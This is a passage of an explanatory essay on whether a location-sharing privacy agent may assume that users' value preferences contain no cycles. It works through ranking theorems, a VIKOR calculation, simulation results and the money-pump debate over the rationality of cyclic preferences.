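If the comparisons contain no cycles, we can rank the values in a way that agrees with all of them. We start from any value and, whenever another value beats the current one, move to that one. We can never return to a value we have already visited, because that would complete a cycle, and there are only finitely many values, so we must stop at one that nothing beats. We put it first in the ranking and remove it, along with its comparisons. Removing comparisons cannot create a cycle, so we can find an unbeaten value among the rest, put it second, and repeat until none remain. Whenever v ≻ u, the ranking places v above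 u, because we could not have picked u while v was still there.

We can turn a ranking of n values into weights by assigning n to the first value, n − 1 to the second, and so on down to 1. If v ≻ u, then v ranks higher than u and has the larger weight.

*From weights to acyclic comparisons.* Suppose that weights exist and that the comparisons nevertheless contain a cycle. For Frank's cycle recognition ≻ privacy ≻ pleasure ≻ recognition, the weights would have to satisfy

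w(recognition) > w(privacy) > w(pleasure) > w(recognition)

so w(recognition) would be greater than itself, which is impossible. The same argument works for a cycle of any length.

The step from comparisons to a ranking is the finite case of a theorem that Edward Szpilrajn proved in 1930. As Bossert and Suzumura state it, any relation that is transitive and asymmetric (v ≻ u and u ≻ v never both hold) can be extended to a complete relation that is still transitive and asymmetric. Suzumura later showed that his consistency condition can replace transitivity in the version of the theorem that allows ties, and that no weaker condition is enough. A record with ties therefore has a ranking that respects all its answers exactly when it is Suzumura consistent. For finitely many values, the same condition guarantees weights that are equal wherever the record has a tie.

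The equivalence can fail for infinite sets. Suppose we rank combinations of recognition and privacy, where each can take any value from 0 to 1. The combination with more recognition always ranks higher, and privacy only decides between combinations with equal recognition, much as in Griffin's trumping. This ranking contains no cycle, but Gorno and Monteiro show that no numbers can represent it. For each level of recognition, the numbers for no privacy and full privacy would be the ends of an interval. Intervals for different levels could not overlap, so each would contain a fraction that no other contains. This is impossible because there are more levels between 0 and 1 than there are fractions. Weights for Gimli's four values don't have this problem, but numerical scores for every possible amount of each value might.

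### What the weights add and lose

The theorem guarantees that suitable weights exist, but many different sets usually fit. At the olympiad, Frank puts pleasure and recognition before privacy and has not compared security with anything. Weights of 4 for pleasure, 3 for recognition, 2 for privacy and 1 for security fit his answers. So do 4 for security, 3 for recognition, 2 for pleasure and 1 for privacy. Each set also implies answers to questions that Gimli never asked, such as whether Frank puts security before privacy.

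Giving equal weights to values that Frank has not compared does not always work, even though it seems more cautious. Suppose he puts recognition before privacy and has not compared security with either. If security had the same weight as each of them, recognition and privacy would also have equal weights, which contradicts his ranking. Gorno and Monteiro give an example of the same form. They also point out that equal numbers do not show whether two options are tied or not comparable. A program that has to identify which values Frank has not compared must therefore keep his original comparisons alongside the weights.

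The weights do not measure how strong a preference is, either. Singh and Davidov study comparisons with strengths, starting from the standard model, in which each strength equals the difference between two scores. Suppose Frank prefers recognition to privacy by 2, privacy to pleasure by 2, and recognition to pleasure by only 1. His preferences form a ranking, so the theorem's weights exist. But no scores have these differences, because the first two would put recognition 4 points above pleasure rather than 1.

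Singh and Davidov split such answers into a part that comes from scores and a cyclic part. Here the scores put recognition 1 above privacy and privacy 1 above pleasure. The cyclic part adds 1 to the strength of recognition over privacy, privacy over pleasure, and pleasure over recognition. That raises the first two strengths from 1 to 2 and lowers the strength of recognition over pleasure from 2 to 1. If the cyclic part were more than twice as large, pleasure would come out ahead of recognition and the order would be a cycle. Singh and Davidov therefore distinguish cyclicality, which concerns the strengths, from intransitivity, which concerns the resulting order. The 2020 tuples contain no strengths, so a cyclic part can be detected in them only if it is large enough to reverse an answer.

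### Checking a record for cycles

The method for building a ranking is also a way to test for cycles. Computer scientists call it topological sorting, and commonly use it to schedule tasks when some must finish before others can start. Suppose Frank has given Gimli four answers:

recognition ≻ privacy, recognition ≻ pleasure, privacy ≻ security, pleasure ≻ security

For each value, the program counts the comparisons that put another value before it. It places a value with a count of zero next in the ranking and removes that value's comparisons from the remaining counts. The table shows the counts at the start of each step.

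| Step | Recognition | Privacy | Pleasure | Security | Placed next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | Recognition |
| 2 | – | 0 | 0 | 2 | Privacy |
| 3 | – | – | 0 | 1 | Pleasure |
| 4 | – | – | – | 0 | Security |

At step 2, privacy and pleasure both have a count of zero, so the program could have placed pleasure first instead. The program has such a choice exactly when more than one ranking without ties fits the record. Here, two rankings fit because Frank has not compared privacy with pleasure.

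Suppose instead that his answers are recognition ≻ privacy, privacy ≻ pleasure, pleasure ≻ security and security ≻ privacy. The counts start at 0 for recognition, 2 for privacy, and 1 each for pleasure and security. The program places recognition, which lowers privacy to 1 and leaves no value at 0. Each of the three remaining values has another remaining value before it, so they must contain a cycle. To find it, the program starts from any remaining value and keeps moving to a remaining value that comes before the current one until it reaches some value twice. In a larger record, some remaining values may be outside the cycle but come after one of its members.

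If a record contains ties, the program first groups values that ties connect, directly or through other values. If the record has a strict comparison between two values in the same group, it is not Suzumura consistent. Otherwise the program sorts the groups as if they were single values. Frank's record with two ties fails the first check because the ties put all three values in one group and the record also contains the strict comparison recognition ≻ privacy.

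The check's running time grows in proportion to the number of values plus the number of comparisons. A complete record for four values has 4 + 6 = 10 items, and one for a Rokeach list of 18 values has 18 + 153 = 171. At 10 per context, the 40 contexts in the location survey would total 400 items, which a phone could check almost instantly. Computing time is therefore no reason to assume that a user's answers are acyclic instead of checking them. Asking the questions takes far more effort than running the check, and deciding what to do when the check finds a cycle may too.

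### How much the condition excludes

If a person prefers one value to the other in every pair, each pair has two possible answers. A set of n values has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so there are 2^(n(n − 1)/2) possible patterns of answers. The patterns without cycles are exactly the rankings without ties, and there are n! of them (n × (n − 1) × … × 1).

| Values | Pairs | Possible patterns | Acyclic patterns | Share acyclic |
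|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 8 | 6 | 75% |
| 4 | 6 | 64 | 24 | 37.5% |
| 5 | 10 | 1,024 | 120 | 11.7% |
| 10 | 45 | about 3.5 × 10¹³ | 3,628,800 | about 1 in 9.7 million |

For three values, the condition excludes two patterns, the cycle in each direction. For four, it excludes 40. In 24 of these, a cycle runs through all four values. In the other 16, three values form a cycle and the fourth is either preferred to all of them or less preferred than all of them. So 8 of the 40 excluded patterns still have one value that is preferred to all the others. For ten values, the number of basic values in Schwartz's theory, the condition excludes nearly every possible pattern.

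These shares are the chances that someone who answers every question by tossing a coin will pass. Someone who follows a fixed ranking always passes. Three acyclic answers are therefore only weak evidence of an underlying ranking, since coin tosses would pass three times in four. But acyclic answers to all 45 questions about ten values would be very hard to explain by luck.

The condition excludes a much smaller share of patterns when a record may have gaps. If each of the three pairs formed by three values can go either way or stay blank, there are 27 patterns, and only the two cycles fail. With four values, 543 of 729 patterns are acyclic. The condition excludes a larger share when pairs can be tied instead of blank. Only 13 of 27 patterns are then Suzumura consistent for three values, and 75 of 729 for four. The 2020 tuples have no sign for a tie, so a program that checks them would treat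 a tie as a blank. For three values, it would accept 12 patterns that no ranking fits.

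## From comparisons to an action

A record that passes the check for cycles still only compares values, but Gimli has to choose among sharing policies. To get from the comparisons to a policy, Ajmeri and colleagues use VIKOR, a method for choosing among options when criteria conflict. Opricovic and Tzeng (2004), in *Compromise solution by MCDM methods*, describe its result as a compromise, meaning the available option closest to an ideal one that would be best on every criterion. The no-cycle assumption matters here because VIKOR needs a weight for each value.

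### The Times Square calculation

The worked example is Frank's meeting with Harold in Times Square. Harold has forbidden Frank to share his location publicly, and Frank's promise to Grace still holds. Gimli can share the location with everyone, with common friends, or only with Grace. Frank's four values and Harold's four count as eight separate criteria.

For each criterion v and action a, Gimli estimates a utility f(v, a), which measures how far the action promotes the value. The estimate depends on how well the action complies with the norms that apply and on the sanctions for breaking them. Gimli then finds the best utility f*(v) and the worst utility f⁻(v) that any of the actions gives, and calculates a weighted shortfall:

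d(v, a) = w(v) × (f*(v) − f(v, a)) / (f*(v) − f⁻(v))

The shortfall is 0 for the action that is best on v and equals the weight w(v) for the action that is worst. If all the actions do equally well on v, Gimli sets the shortfall to 0 for each of them. For example, Frank's recognition has a weight of 2. Its utilities are 1 for sharing with everyone, 0.5 for sharing with common friends and 0 for sharing with Grace alone, so the shortfalls are 0, 1 and 2.

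S(a) is the sum of an action's shortfalls, and R(a) is the largest of them. Q(a) blends the two, with a setting k between 0 and 1:

Q(a) = k × (S(a) − S*) / (S⁻ − S*) + (1 − k) × (R(a) − R*) / (R⁻ − R*)

S* and R* are the lowest values of S and R among the actions, and S⁻ and R⁻ are the highest. Lower is better for all three measures. The table leaves out the four criteria on which the actions do equally well, and uses k = 0.5 as Ajmeri and colleagues do.

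| | Everyone | Common friends | Only Grace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frank's pleasure (weight 2) | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Frank's recognition (weight 2) | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Frank's security (weight 1) | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Harold's privacy (weight 4) | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| S, the sum | 4.5 | 6 | 5 |
| R, the largest | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Q, the blend | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.17 |

For sharing only with Grace, Q is 0.5 × (5 − 4.5)/(6 − 4.5) + 0.5 × (2 − 2)/(4 − 2), or about 0.17. Sharing with everyone has the lowest total shortfall, but it leaves Harold with a very large one, so sharing only with Grace has the lowest Q. If k were above 0.75, sharing with everyone would have a lower Q than sharing only with Grace.

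Ajmeri and colleagues include S to keep total utility high and R for fairness, following John Rawls's principle that a society should make its worst-off members as well off as possible. They describe R as the worst regret of any individual, but the formula takes the largest shortfall on a single value. Sharing only with Grace gives Frank shortfalls of 2 on pleasure, 2 on recognition and 1 on security. These total 5, while a public post gives Harold a total of 4. If R were the largest total shortfall of any person, it would be 4, 4 and 5, and the public post would win. Frank loses out in the published calculation partly because his losses are spread over three values.

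Under Ajmeri and colleagues' rule, the action with the lowest Q wins outright only if it beats the runner-up by at least a threshold h or has the lowest S and R as well. Sharing only with Grace has the lowest Q but not the lowest S, so it wins outright only if h is at most 0.33. Ajmeri and colleagues say that h reflects the user's attitude to risk, but they give no value for it. Opricovic and Tzeng set the threshold at 1/(J − 1) for J options, which is 0.5 here. With that threshold, Gimli may pick any action whose Q is within 0.5 of the lowest, including the public post that Harold has forbidden.

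The case is this close partly because the scores for Frank's security are odd. A public post gets 0.5, a post to common friends gets 1, and telling only his mother gets 0. If the scores were 0, 0.5 and 1, telling only Grace would have the lowest S, R and Q, and the threshold would not matter.

### Where the comparisons enter

This calculation uses Frank's and Harold's value preferences only as weights. Opricovic and Tzeng (2007) likewise describe the weights as expressing the decision maker's preference. The seven steps that Ajmeri and colleagues list do not use the tuples. Users assign the weights by cardinal voting, that is, by giving ratings on a fixed scale, and the procedure does not check these ratings against the tuples.

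A weight also contains information that no comparison supplies, and that information can change which action Gimli takes. Harold puts privacy before his other three values, which each have a weight of 1, so any weight above 1 for privacy would fit his three comparisons. If it were 1.5 instead of 4, S would be 2, 3.5 and 5, R would be 1.5, 1.5 and 2, and Gimli would post publicly. Posting publicly ties with sharing only with Grace when the weight is between 2 and 3, and sharing only with Grace wins when it is above 3. Opricovic and Tzeng recommend calculating such ranges, which they call weight stability intervals, to see how far a result depends on the exact weights.

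VIKOR does avoid one problem that weights can cause. In Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues' example, a driver's best route changed when efficiency was measured in minutes instead of hours. VIKOR divides each difference by the range between best and worst, so the unit cancels out. But the range depends on which actions are available. If Gimli could not share with common friends, the action that came last, Frank's best possible security score would fall from 1 to 0.5, and the public post would no longer have a shortfall on security. S would then be 4 for the public post and 5 for Grace alone, R would be 4 and 2, and both would have a Q of 0.5, a tie instead of a win. Opricovic and Tzeng acknowledge that adding or removing an option can affect the ranking, and think this is logical if one sees the ranking as a competition.

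Weights can therefore do more than the comparisons justify, but they cannot encode a cycle. A user with cyclic preferences can still fill in the ratings, though any numbers she gives will conflict with at least one of her comparisons.

### One cycle, three different actions

An invented example shows how much can depend on which comparison that is. Suppose that Frank is running in a city race at night, and that in this context he holds

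privacy ≻ recognition, recognition ≻ security, security ≻ privacy

Gimli would rather run unnoticed than have strangers cheer him on, and he would rather have the cheering than be watched over by the marshals. But he would rather have the marshals watch over him than run with nobody knowing where he is. He can stay silent, which gives him privacy, post publicly, which gives him recognition, or send his live location to the marshals, which gives him security. Each action has a utility of 1 for the value it provides and 0 for the other two.

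No weights fit all three comparisons, so we drop one. The other two determine a ranking, and we give its first, second and third values weights of 3, 2 and 1.

| Comparison dropped | Ranking left | Chosen action |
|---|---|---|
| security ≻ privacy | privacy, recognition, security | Stay silent |
| privacy ≻ recognition | recognition, security, privacy | Post publicly |
| recognition ≻ security | security, privacy, recognition | Tell the marshals |

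In the first row, silence falls short by 2 on recognition and 1 on security, so S = 3 and R = 2. The public post has S = 4 and R = 3, and telling the marshals has S = 5 and R = 3. With k = 0.5, Q is 0 for silence, 0.75 for the post and 1 for the marshals. The other two rows give the same figures with the actions rotated. Each action is therefore the clear winner in one row and last in another.

The winner in each row has the lowest S, R and Q, so it would win with any k and any threshold. To a designer, the scores would seem to give a clear recommendation, but the winner depends entirely on which of Frank's three answers the program ignored. There are systematic ways to decide which comparison to drop, but neither VIKOR nor the three answers provides one.

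Giving all three values the same weight does not help either, because every action then has S = 2 and R = 1, and both fractions in the formula for Q become zero divided by zero. Ajmeri and colleagues make an exception for a value on which all actions do equally well, but not for actions that tie on S and R. A programmer would have to add a rule for this case, and Gimli would presumably pick an action at random.

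A cycle among values does harm only when no available action serves all of them well. If Gimli had a fourth action with a utility of 0.8 on each value, perhaps sharing the location with a friend at the finish line, that action would win in all three rows. Its total shortfall would be 0.2 × 6 = 1.2, compared with 3 for the next best action.

### Unbeaten options

The race example illustrates a general result from the theory of choice. An option is unbeaten in a set if the person prefers no other option in the set to it. When a preference relation over a finite set is complete, every non-empty subset has an unbeaten option exactly when the relation is acyclic. *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* (2017) presents this result alongside the economist Amartya Sen's 1971 work on consistent choice, and notes that transitivity is usually defended mainly because it ensures that unbeaten options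 exist. The result shows that acyclicity, a weaker condition, is enough to ensure this.

If the comparisons contain no cycles, every subset of values has an unbeaten member, by the same argument we used at each step of building the ranking. If they contain a cycle, the subset made up of only the values in that cycle has no unbeaten member, because each value loses to the one before it. In the race example, each action serves a single value, so the actions compare the same way the values do. Silence loses to the marshals, the marshals lose to the post, and the post loses to silence.

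The words "every subset" matter because someone whose preferences among three options form a cycle may still prefer a fourth option to all three. That person has an unbeaten option only while the fourth is available. Gimli cannot count on it being available if the phone sometimes has no signal or Frank's friends have left the app.

Errors in comparisons near the top of a ranking also change choices more often than errors near the bottom. Nishimura and Ok (2022), in *A class of dissimilarity semimetrics for preference relations*, measure the difference between two sets of preferences by comparing their unbeaten options in every menu. Five ranked options form 26 menus of at least two. Reversing the top two changes the choice in 8 of these menus, while reversing the bottom two changes it in only one. Similarly, a wrongly dropped comparison near the bottom of a ranking may never affect what Gimli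 does.

Completeness matters less than the statement of the result suggests. *Global preferential consistency for the topological sorting-based maximal spanning tree problem* (2012) states that the equivalence between acyclicity and unbeaten options also holds when comparisons are missing. Completeness ensures that an unbeaten option is at least as good as every other. Without it, an option may be unbeaten only because nobody asked about it, as security is in Frank's olympiad record.

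Sen's work also gives two conditions that together imply a chooser behaves as if picking the unbeaten options under one fixed set of comparisons. The contraction condition requires that an option chosen from a menu is still chosen when other options are removed. The expansion condition requires that an option chosen from each of two menus is also chosen from the two combined.

VIKOR does not satisfy the expansion condition, even with the acyclic preferences of the Times Square example. If we choose by lowest Q, the public post ties with telling Grace when only those two actions are available, and beats telling common friends when only those two are available. When all three actions are available, telling Grace wins alone. No fixed set of comparisons between the three actions, with or without cycles, would produce these choices. So the no-cycle assumption allows Gimli to calculate an answer,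 but does not make its answers consistent when the available actions change.

The need for acyclicity also depends on having a finite number of options. *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* reports Hugo Sonnenschein's proof that continuous and convex preferences, even intransitive ones, leave an unbeaten option in any compact, convex set. A convex set includes all mixtures of its members, such as a lottery between two policies. An agent could therefore choose from such a set without a ranking, but Gimli, as Ajmeri and colleagues describe it, has only a short list of policies and no lotteries.

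### Comparisons that nobody asked for

Designers can also use the assumption to reduce the number of questions Gimli asks. If Frank's preferences in a context form a ranking, Gimli can infer some of his answers from others. One method ranks the first two values, then inserts each new value by comparing it with the middle of the list, then with the middle of the half where it belongs, and so on. This takes at most 59 questions for a Rokeach list of 18 values, compared with 153 if Gimli asked about every pair. For four values it takes at most five questions instead of six, so the saving across the location survey's 40 contexts could be as little as 40 questions out of 240.

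When the recorded comparisons contain no cycles, adding every comparison that follows by chaining is also the most cautious way to make them transitive. Nishimura and Ok prove that, for strict preferences, no other transitive extension makes smaller changes, across all menus, to which options are unbeaten. Suppose Frank has said only that privacy comes before recognition and recognition before security. Chaining adds that privacy comes before security. The choice among all three values stays the same, because privacy was already the only unbeaten one. The only choice that changes is between privacy and security, where Gimli previously had no answer.

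With the full cycle, chaining gives contradictory comparisons. Privacy ≻ recognition and recognition ≻ security give privacy ≻ security, although Frank said the opposite. Combining this with his answer, security ≻ privacy, gives privacy ≻ privacy. We can start at any value and follow the cycle to any other value or back to the same one, so all nine statements of the form "v comes before w" follow, including the three that put a value before itself. A program could therefore find a chain to support any action.

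A program that stores weak preferences would make a different error. Chaining "at least as good as" around the cycle makes each value at least as good as every other, so Frank would appear indifferent among all three. Gorno and Monteiro's strong acyclicity rules out this loss of strict comparisons. In both cases, chaining can also lead to unjustified conclusions about values outside the cycle. If Frank also puts pleasure before privacy, chaining places pleasure before recognition and security too, even though his preferences form no ranking that would justify this.

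Chaining alone still can't prove that privacy comes before pleasure, because no arrow leads from the cycle to pleasure. But a program that also uses ordinary logic and the rule that v ≻ w excludes w ≻ v could derive a contradiction from the cycle. In ordinary logic every statement follows from a contradiction, so the program could then prove that privacy comes before pleasure, along with any statement about values that Frank has never compared with anything.

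If Gimli skips the third question and so misses the cycle, the order of the questions determines the action. If Gimli asks first about privacy and recognition, then about recognition and security, Frank's answers give the ranking in which silence wins. The public post wins if Gimli asks first about recognition and security, then about security and privacy. Asking first about security and privacy, then about privacy and recognition, leads to the marshals. Frank answers each question the same way in every order, and none of the three records contains a cycle.

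Programs can also infer value preferences without asking for comparisons. *Aggregating value systems for decision support* (Lera-Leri, Liscio and colleagues, 2024) uses data from a consultation on energy policy in a Dutch municipality. Residents divided 100 points among six policy options and wrote down their reasons. In an example of a method by Siebert and colleagues, a resident gives points to large-scale energy generation in a few places and mentions nature and landscape, then gives points to becoming a major energy supplier and mentions cooperation. Both values are relevant to both options. One can infer from the first reason that the resident puts landscape before cooperation, and from the second the reverse.

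The method removes this two-step cycle by marking cooperation as irrelevant to the first option and landscape as irrelevant to the second. The resident may have meant this, but the change could also hide a real conflict or a priority that depends on the option. The program scores each value by adding the points of the options to which it is relevant. With 30, 40, 10 and 20 points on four options, the five values in the example score 100, 90, 80, 80 and 70. If two values tie and the resident's reasons mention only one of them, that one ranks higher. Lera-Leri and colleagues define value preferences in this case study as a transitive ranking that covers every pair, so the scoring would also remove any longer cycle.

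### Elessar's experiment

Ajmeri and colleagues tested their method in simulations based on their location survey of 58 students, 81% of them men. The students also reported how comfortable they were sharing personal information. They chose their sharing policies twice, and before the second round they read which values each policy would promote or demote.

The main simulation had 580 agents, each with the choices and privacy attitude of one student. The agents moved at random among eight places for 2,000 steps, and the researchers ran each setting three times. They compared Elessar with three simpler strategies. The "primary" strategy considers only the phone's owner, the "conservative" one picks the most restrictive of the policies that the people involved prefer, and the "majority" one picks the most common of those policies.

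| Strategy | Social experience | Best individual | Worst individual | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elessar | 1.305 | 3.071 | −0.568 | 0.279 |
| Primary | 1.226 | 3.013 | −1.138 | 0.247 |
| Conservative | 1.065 | 3.069 | −1.554 | 0.218 |
| Majority | 1.276 | 3.075 | −1.154 | 0.241 |

Social experience is the average utility across the society. The next two columns give the average highest and lowest utility that anyone received in an interaction. Fairness is 1 divided by the gap between the best-off and worst-off users over a period. Elessar's lead over the other strategies was statistically significant on every measure except the best individual experience, where majority choice did slightly better.

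The researchers repeated the comparison in societies made up mostly of cautious, conscientious or casual users. Elessar had the best worst-case score and the highest fairness in all three. It also had the highest social experience, except among casual users, where majority choice scored 1.387 and Elessar 1.383. In the cautious society, Elessar scored higher than majority choice on social experience, 1.253 to 1.200, and the conservative strategy was the least fair. These results contradict the discussion section, where the researchers describe a cautious society in which majority choice gave the highest social experience and the least fairness.

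The worst-case gain is large and appears in every society, so the experiment supports using VIKOR when the choice affects several people. It is weaker evidence that real users would be more satisfied, because no user rated an Elessar agent's decisions. Instead, the researchers calculated everyone's experience as a weighted sum of utilities they had preset to fit the students' choices. They lowered the utility by an assumed amount when the chosen policy differed from a user's favourite.

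The experiment could not test the no-cycle assumption because the students never compared one value with another, so they could not give cyclic answers. The preset numbers could not have represented such answers either.

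## Whether cyclic preferences are irrational

Ajmeri and colleagues give no reason for assuming that a user's value preferences contain no cycles. A well-known argument from philosophers of rational choice is that an exploiter can make a person with cyclic preferences pay for something she already has. Nearly all of the philosophical literature on cyclic preferences concerns preferences between options, such as jobs or cups of coffee, and only part of it applies to preferences between values.

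### The money pump

In *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I* (Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes, 1955), a man called Mr S. can choose to be a full professor on $5,000, an associate professor on $5,500 or an assistant professor on $6,000. He prefers the full to the associate professorship because the prestige outweighs the small difference in salary, and the associate to the assistant professorship for the same reason. But he prefers the assistant to the full professorship, because the extra $1,000 outweighs the difference in rank.

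Davidson and colleagues grant that each of these reasons may be a good one, but object that the three preferences together make a rational choice impossible, because for each option there is another Mr S. prefers. They imagine that he is an assistant professor and that his head of department offers him the associate professorship for $25. Mr S. pays, then pays another $25 for the full professorship. The head then points out that Mr S. would rather be an assistant professor, and offers to arrange that too. If Mr S. pays a third time, he is back where he started and $75 poorer, and the head can repeat the same offers.

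Levy (2014), in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*, traces the money-pump argument to this passage. The argument relies on three assumptions about Mr S. He must prefer each post he is offered by some margin, or he would not pay for the swap. His preferences must also last, because otherwise, as Davidson and colleagues point out, each choice could come from a rational but momentary ranking. Finally, he must treat every offer as if it were the last, which is the assumption critics attacked first.

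### Seeing the trades coming

In 1986 the philosopher Frederic Schick replied that a person who sees "which way the wind is blowing" will stop trading. Rabinowicz (2000), in *Money Pump with Foresight*, makes this precise with backward induction, which means working out the last choice first and using the result to decide the earlier ones. Suppose Mr S. knows that the head will make the three offers in order and stop as soon as he refuses one. What he ends up with depends on how many he accepts:

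| Offers accepted | What Mr S. has |
|---|---|
| 0 | Assistant professorship |
| 1 | Associate professorship, less $25 |
| 2 | Full professorship, less $50 |
| 3 | Assistant professorship, less $75 |

The payments are too small to change his preferences between posts, so he prefers each row to the one directly above it. If he reached the third offer, he would accept it, so accepting the second would leave him in the last row. He would rather stop with the associate professorship, so he accepts the first offer and refuses the second. He has paid $25 for a post that he prefers to his old one.

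This defence fails if the head is persistent. Rabinowicz changes one rule so that the head repeats any offer Mr S. refuses, until the head has made three offers in all. Mr S. will accept the third offer whichever post he holds by then, because it is the last and he prefers what it gives him. At the second offer, he can foresee that accepting will leave him one row further down the table than refusing. He prefers that outcome, so he accepts the second offer too. He accepts the first for the same reason, since refusing it would leave him with the full professorship less $50, and accepting it leads to the assistant professorship less $75, which he prefers. He therefore pays $75 for the post he started with, knowing from the beginning that he will. Rabinowicz proves the same result for cycles of any length and any number of rounds, as long as the payments never reverse a preference.

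The argument's weak point is now its assumption that Mr S. trusts himself to choose rationally later. To rule out refusing the first offer, he has to predict what he would do after refusing it. But by this reasoning refusing would be a mistake, and a man who has just made one mistake may well expect to make another. Suppose he thinks that after refusing the first offer he would accept the second and then wrongly refuse the third. Refusing the first would then leave him with the associate professorship less $25, which he prefers to the assistant professorship less $75, so he should refuse it, and this stops the pump.

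*A centipede for intransitive preferrers* (Rabinowicz 2001) describes a sequence of choices in which cyclic preferences are self-defeating without this disputed kind of trust, but the agent only misses a bonus and doesn't lose money. *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz 2020) describes a scheme in which the agent does lose money. Suppose Mr S. already has the full professorship and the head announces three offers. Accepting any of them ends the trading.

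1. Pay $25 and keep the full professorship.
2. Swap it for the associate professorship at no charge.
3. Swap it for the assistant professorship at no charge.

Mr S. would accept the third offer, so refusing the second would make him an assistant professor. He would rather be an associate professor, so he would accept the second. Refusing the first would therefore make him an associate professor, and he would rather pay $25 and stay a full professor. So he pays for a post he could have kept for nothing by refusing all three offers.

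In this scheme, every choice that backward induction recommends ends the trading, so Mr S. only needs to trust himself to choose rationally as long as he has made no mistakes. Suppose it were rational to refuse the first offer. He would then reach the second without having made a mistake. If refusing that were rational too, he would reach the third, still without a mistake, and take the assistant professorship, although he could have had the associate professorship, which he prefers. So refusing the second offer is not rational, and he would accept it. But he would then have a post he likes less than the one he could have kept for $25, so refusing the first offer was not rational.

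A longer version of the money pump takes more than a million dollars from anyone who would always pay one more cent for the next swap, however much she had already agreed to pay. Few people have cyclic preferences that would persist through so many payments, but Gustafsson and Rabinowicz need only the first small payment for their argument about rationality.

### What the argument assumes

In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) extends this scheme to cycles of any length and concludes that rational preferences contain no cycles. His argument has six premises, which the table applies to Mr S.

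| Premise | What it means for Mr S. |
|---|---|
| Margin | He still prefers the full to the associate professorship after paying a little for it |
| Backward induction | As long as he has made no mistake, he predicts his later choices and acts on the prediction |
| Separability | Only the choices still open to him matter, and his earlier plans and refusals do not |
| Unexploitability | It is irrational to pay knowingly for what he could have kept for free |
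| Possibility | Somebody could really make him these offers |
| No luck | If his preferences force him to act irrationally in one possible situation, they are irrational in every situation |

Given the last premise, it does not matter how rare such heads of department are. Gustafsson says that he does not aim to show that cyclic preferences are likely to have bad effects. Gimli's designer therefore cannot use the argument to estimate how often Frank would lose by having cyclic preferences.

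In his theory of resolute choice (1990), Edward McClennen rejects separability. A resolute person picks an acceptable outcome from all those she could reach, then carries out the plan that leads to it, even if she would otherwise prefer to deviate later. A resolute Mr S. could decide to keep the full professorship and refuse all three offers. Rabinowicz points out that, to do this, Mr S. must find some outcome acceptable despite the cycle. Rabinowicz calls a cycle benign if the person can still judge something worth choosing from the whole set, and vicious if she cannot, in which case she has no plan to carry out resolutely.

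*Exploiting Cyclic Preference* (Ahmed, 2016) is part of a dispute about backward induction. Gustafsson attributes to Ahmed a policy called self-regulation, under which you avoid, where possible, any choice that could rationally lead to an outcome you would not pick from the complete list. Nobody would pick "full professorship less $25" from a list that also contains "full professorship", so Mr S. refuses the first offer and keeps his money. Gustafsson answers that the proof above still applies, because refusing leads to a post that Mr S. likes less. Ahmed responds that a self-regulating person still avoids exploitation, even if backward induction shows him to be irrational. But Gustafsson is asking whether Mr S.'s preferences are rational, not whether he can avoid losing money.

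Gustafsson also designed a money pump for self-regulators. Suppose Mr S. holds a ticket that gives him a one-third chance of each of the three posts. The head offers to leave him alone for $25. If he refuses, the head will wait for the draw and then offer him, for $50, the post he prefers to the one he drew. He would accept that offer, so paying now gives him an equal chance of each post less $25, and refusing gives him an equal chance of each less $50. He would choose neither from a list that included the free ticket. Since he can't avoid both, self-regulation does not help him, and he pays the $25.

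This version depends on how he compares tickets. Gustafsson requires him to prefer the ticket with the same chances and the smaller payment. But Mr S. could compare them draw by draw. Whichever post he drew, refusing the head's first offer would get him one that he prefers, even after paying $50. On that comparison he should refuse, and the pump fails. Someone with cyclic preferences therefore has to reject one of two rules for comparing tickets that both seem harmless. This is a real drawback, but it is different from being forced to hand over money.

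### Exploitable and still rational

Rabinowicz (2000) accepts that an exploiter can money-pump a person who has cyclic preferences and foresight, but denies that this proves the preferences irrational. We can judge an attitude by its consequences or by the grounds for it, and a well-grounded attitude may have bad consequences.

He draws a comparison with someone who expects brainwashing to make her too sceptical about some claim H. She thinks that if she later gives H a probability of 1/2, its real probability will be 3/4, and she puts the chance that she will later give it 1/2 at 1 in 5. A bookmaker sells her two bets that are fair by her present beliefs. The first costs 1 and pays 5 if her probability becomes 1/2. The second costs 15 and pays 20 if H is true, with a refund if her probability does not become 1/2. If her probability becomes 1/2, the bookmaker buys back the second bet for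 10, which by then seems fair to her, so she gains 4 on the first bet and loses 5 on the second. Otherwise she loses 1 on the first bet and gets a refund on the second, so she loses 1 either way. By adding a small sweetener to each bet, a persistent bookmaker can get her to take them all even if she foresees the loss. Yet her beliefs are reasonable, since she has good evidence that the brainwashing will distort her judgement.

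Rabinowicz concedes that the comparison is imperfect because the woman expects her judgement to get worse, while Mr S. expects his preferences to stay the same. He also compares Mr S. to a married couple who share their possessions. The wife ranks y first, x second and z last, while her husband prefers z to y. An exploiter can get the wife to trade x for y, the husband to trade y for z, and the wife to trade z for x, charging a little each time. Neither of them has cyclic preferences, and each trade is rational for the person who makes it. Rabinowicz suggests that one person's decisions at different times are related much as the couple's are, so the loss shows poor coordination over time rather than irrationality in any single decision.

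This works better for a person who changes her mind than for Mr S., whose preferences stay the same throughout. The couple lose money because they want different things, whereas he loses it because of his own preferences. Still, Rabinowicz is right that the argument depends heavily on Gustafsson's fourth premise. Anyone who thinks rationality applies only to one decision at a time can accept every step of the pump and reject its conclusion.

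### The self-torturer

The best-known case for reasonable cyclic preferences is in *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (Quinn, 1990), in which a man agrees to wear a medical device that passes an electric current through his body. The device has settings from 0 (off) to 1,000, and the increments are so small that he cannot feel the difference between neighbouring settings. Each week he may try out all the settings, then either stay where he is or advance by one. He gets $10,000 for each advance and can never go back.

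At each step he prefers to advance, because he will feel no worse and will be $10,000 richer. But at setting 1,000 he would be in so much pain that he would return all $10,000,000 to turn the device off (the sums are from White 2017). He therefore prefers 1 to 0, 2 to 1, and so on up to 1,000, but prefers 0 to 1,000. The 1,001 settings form a cycle, and none of his preferences looks foolish.

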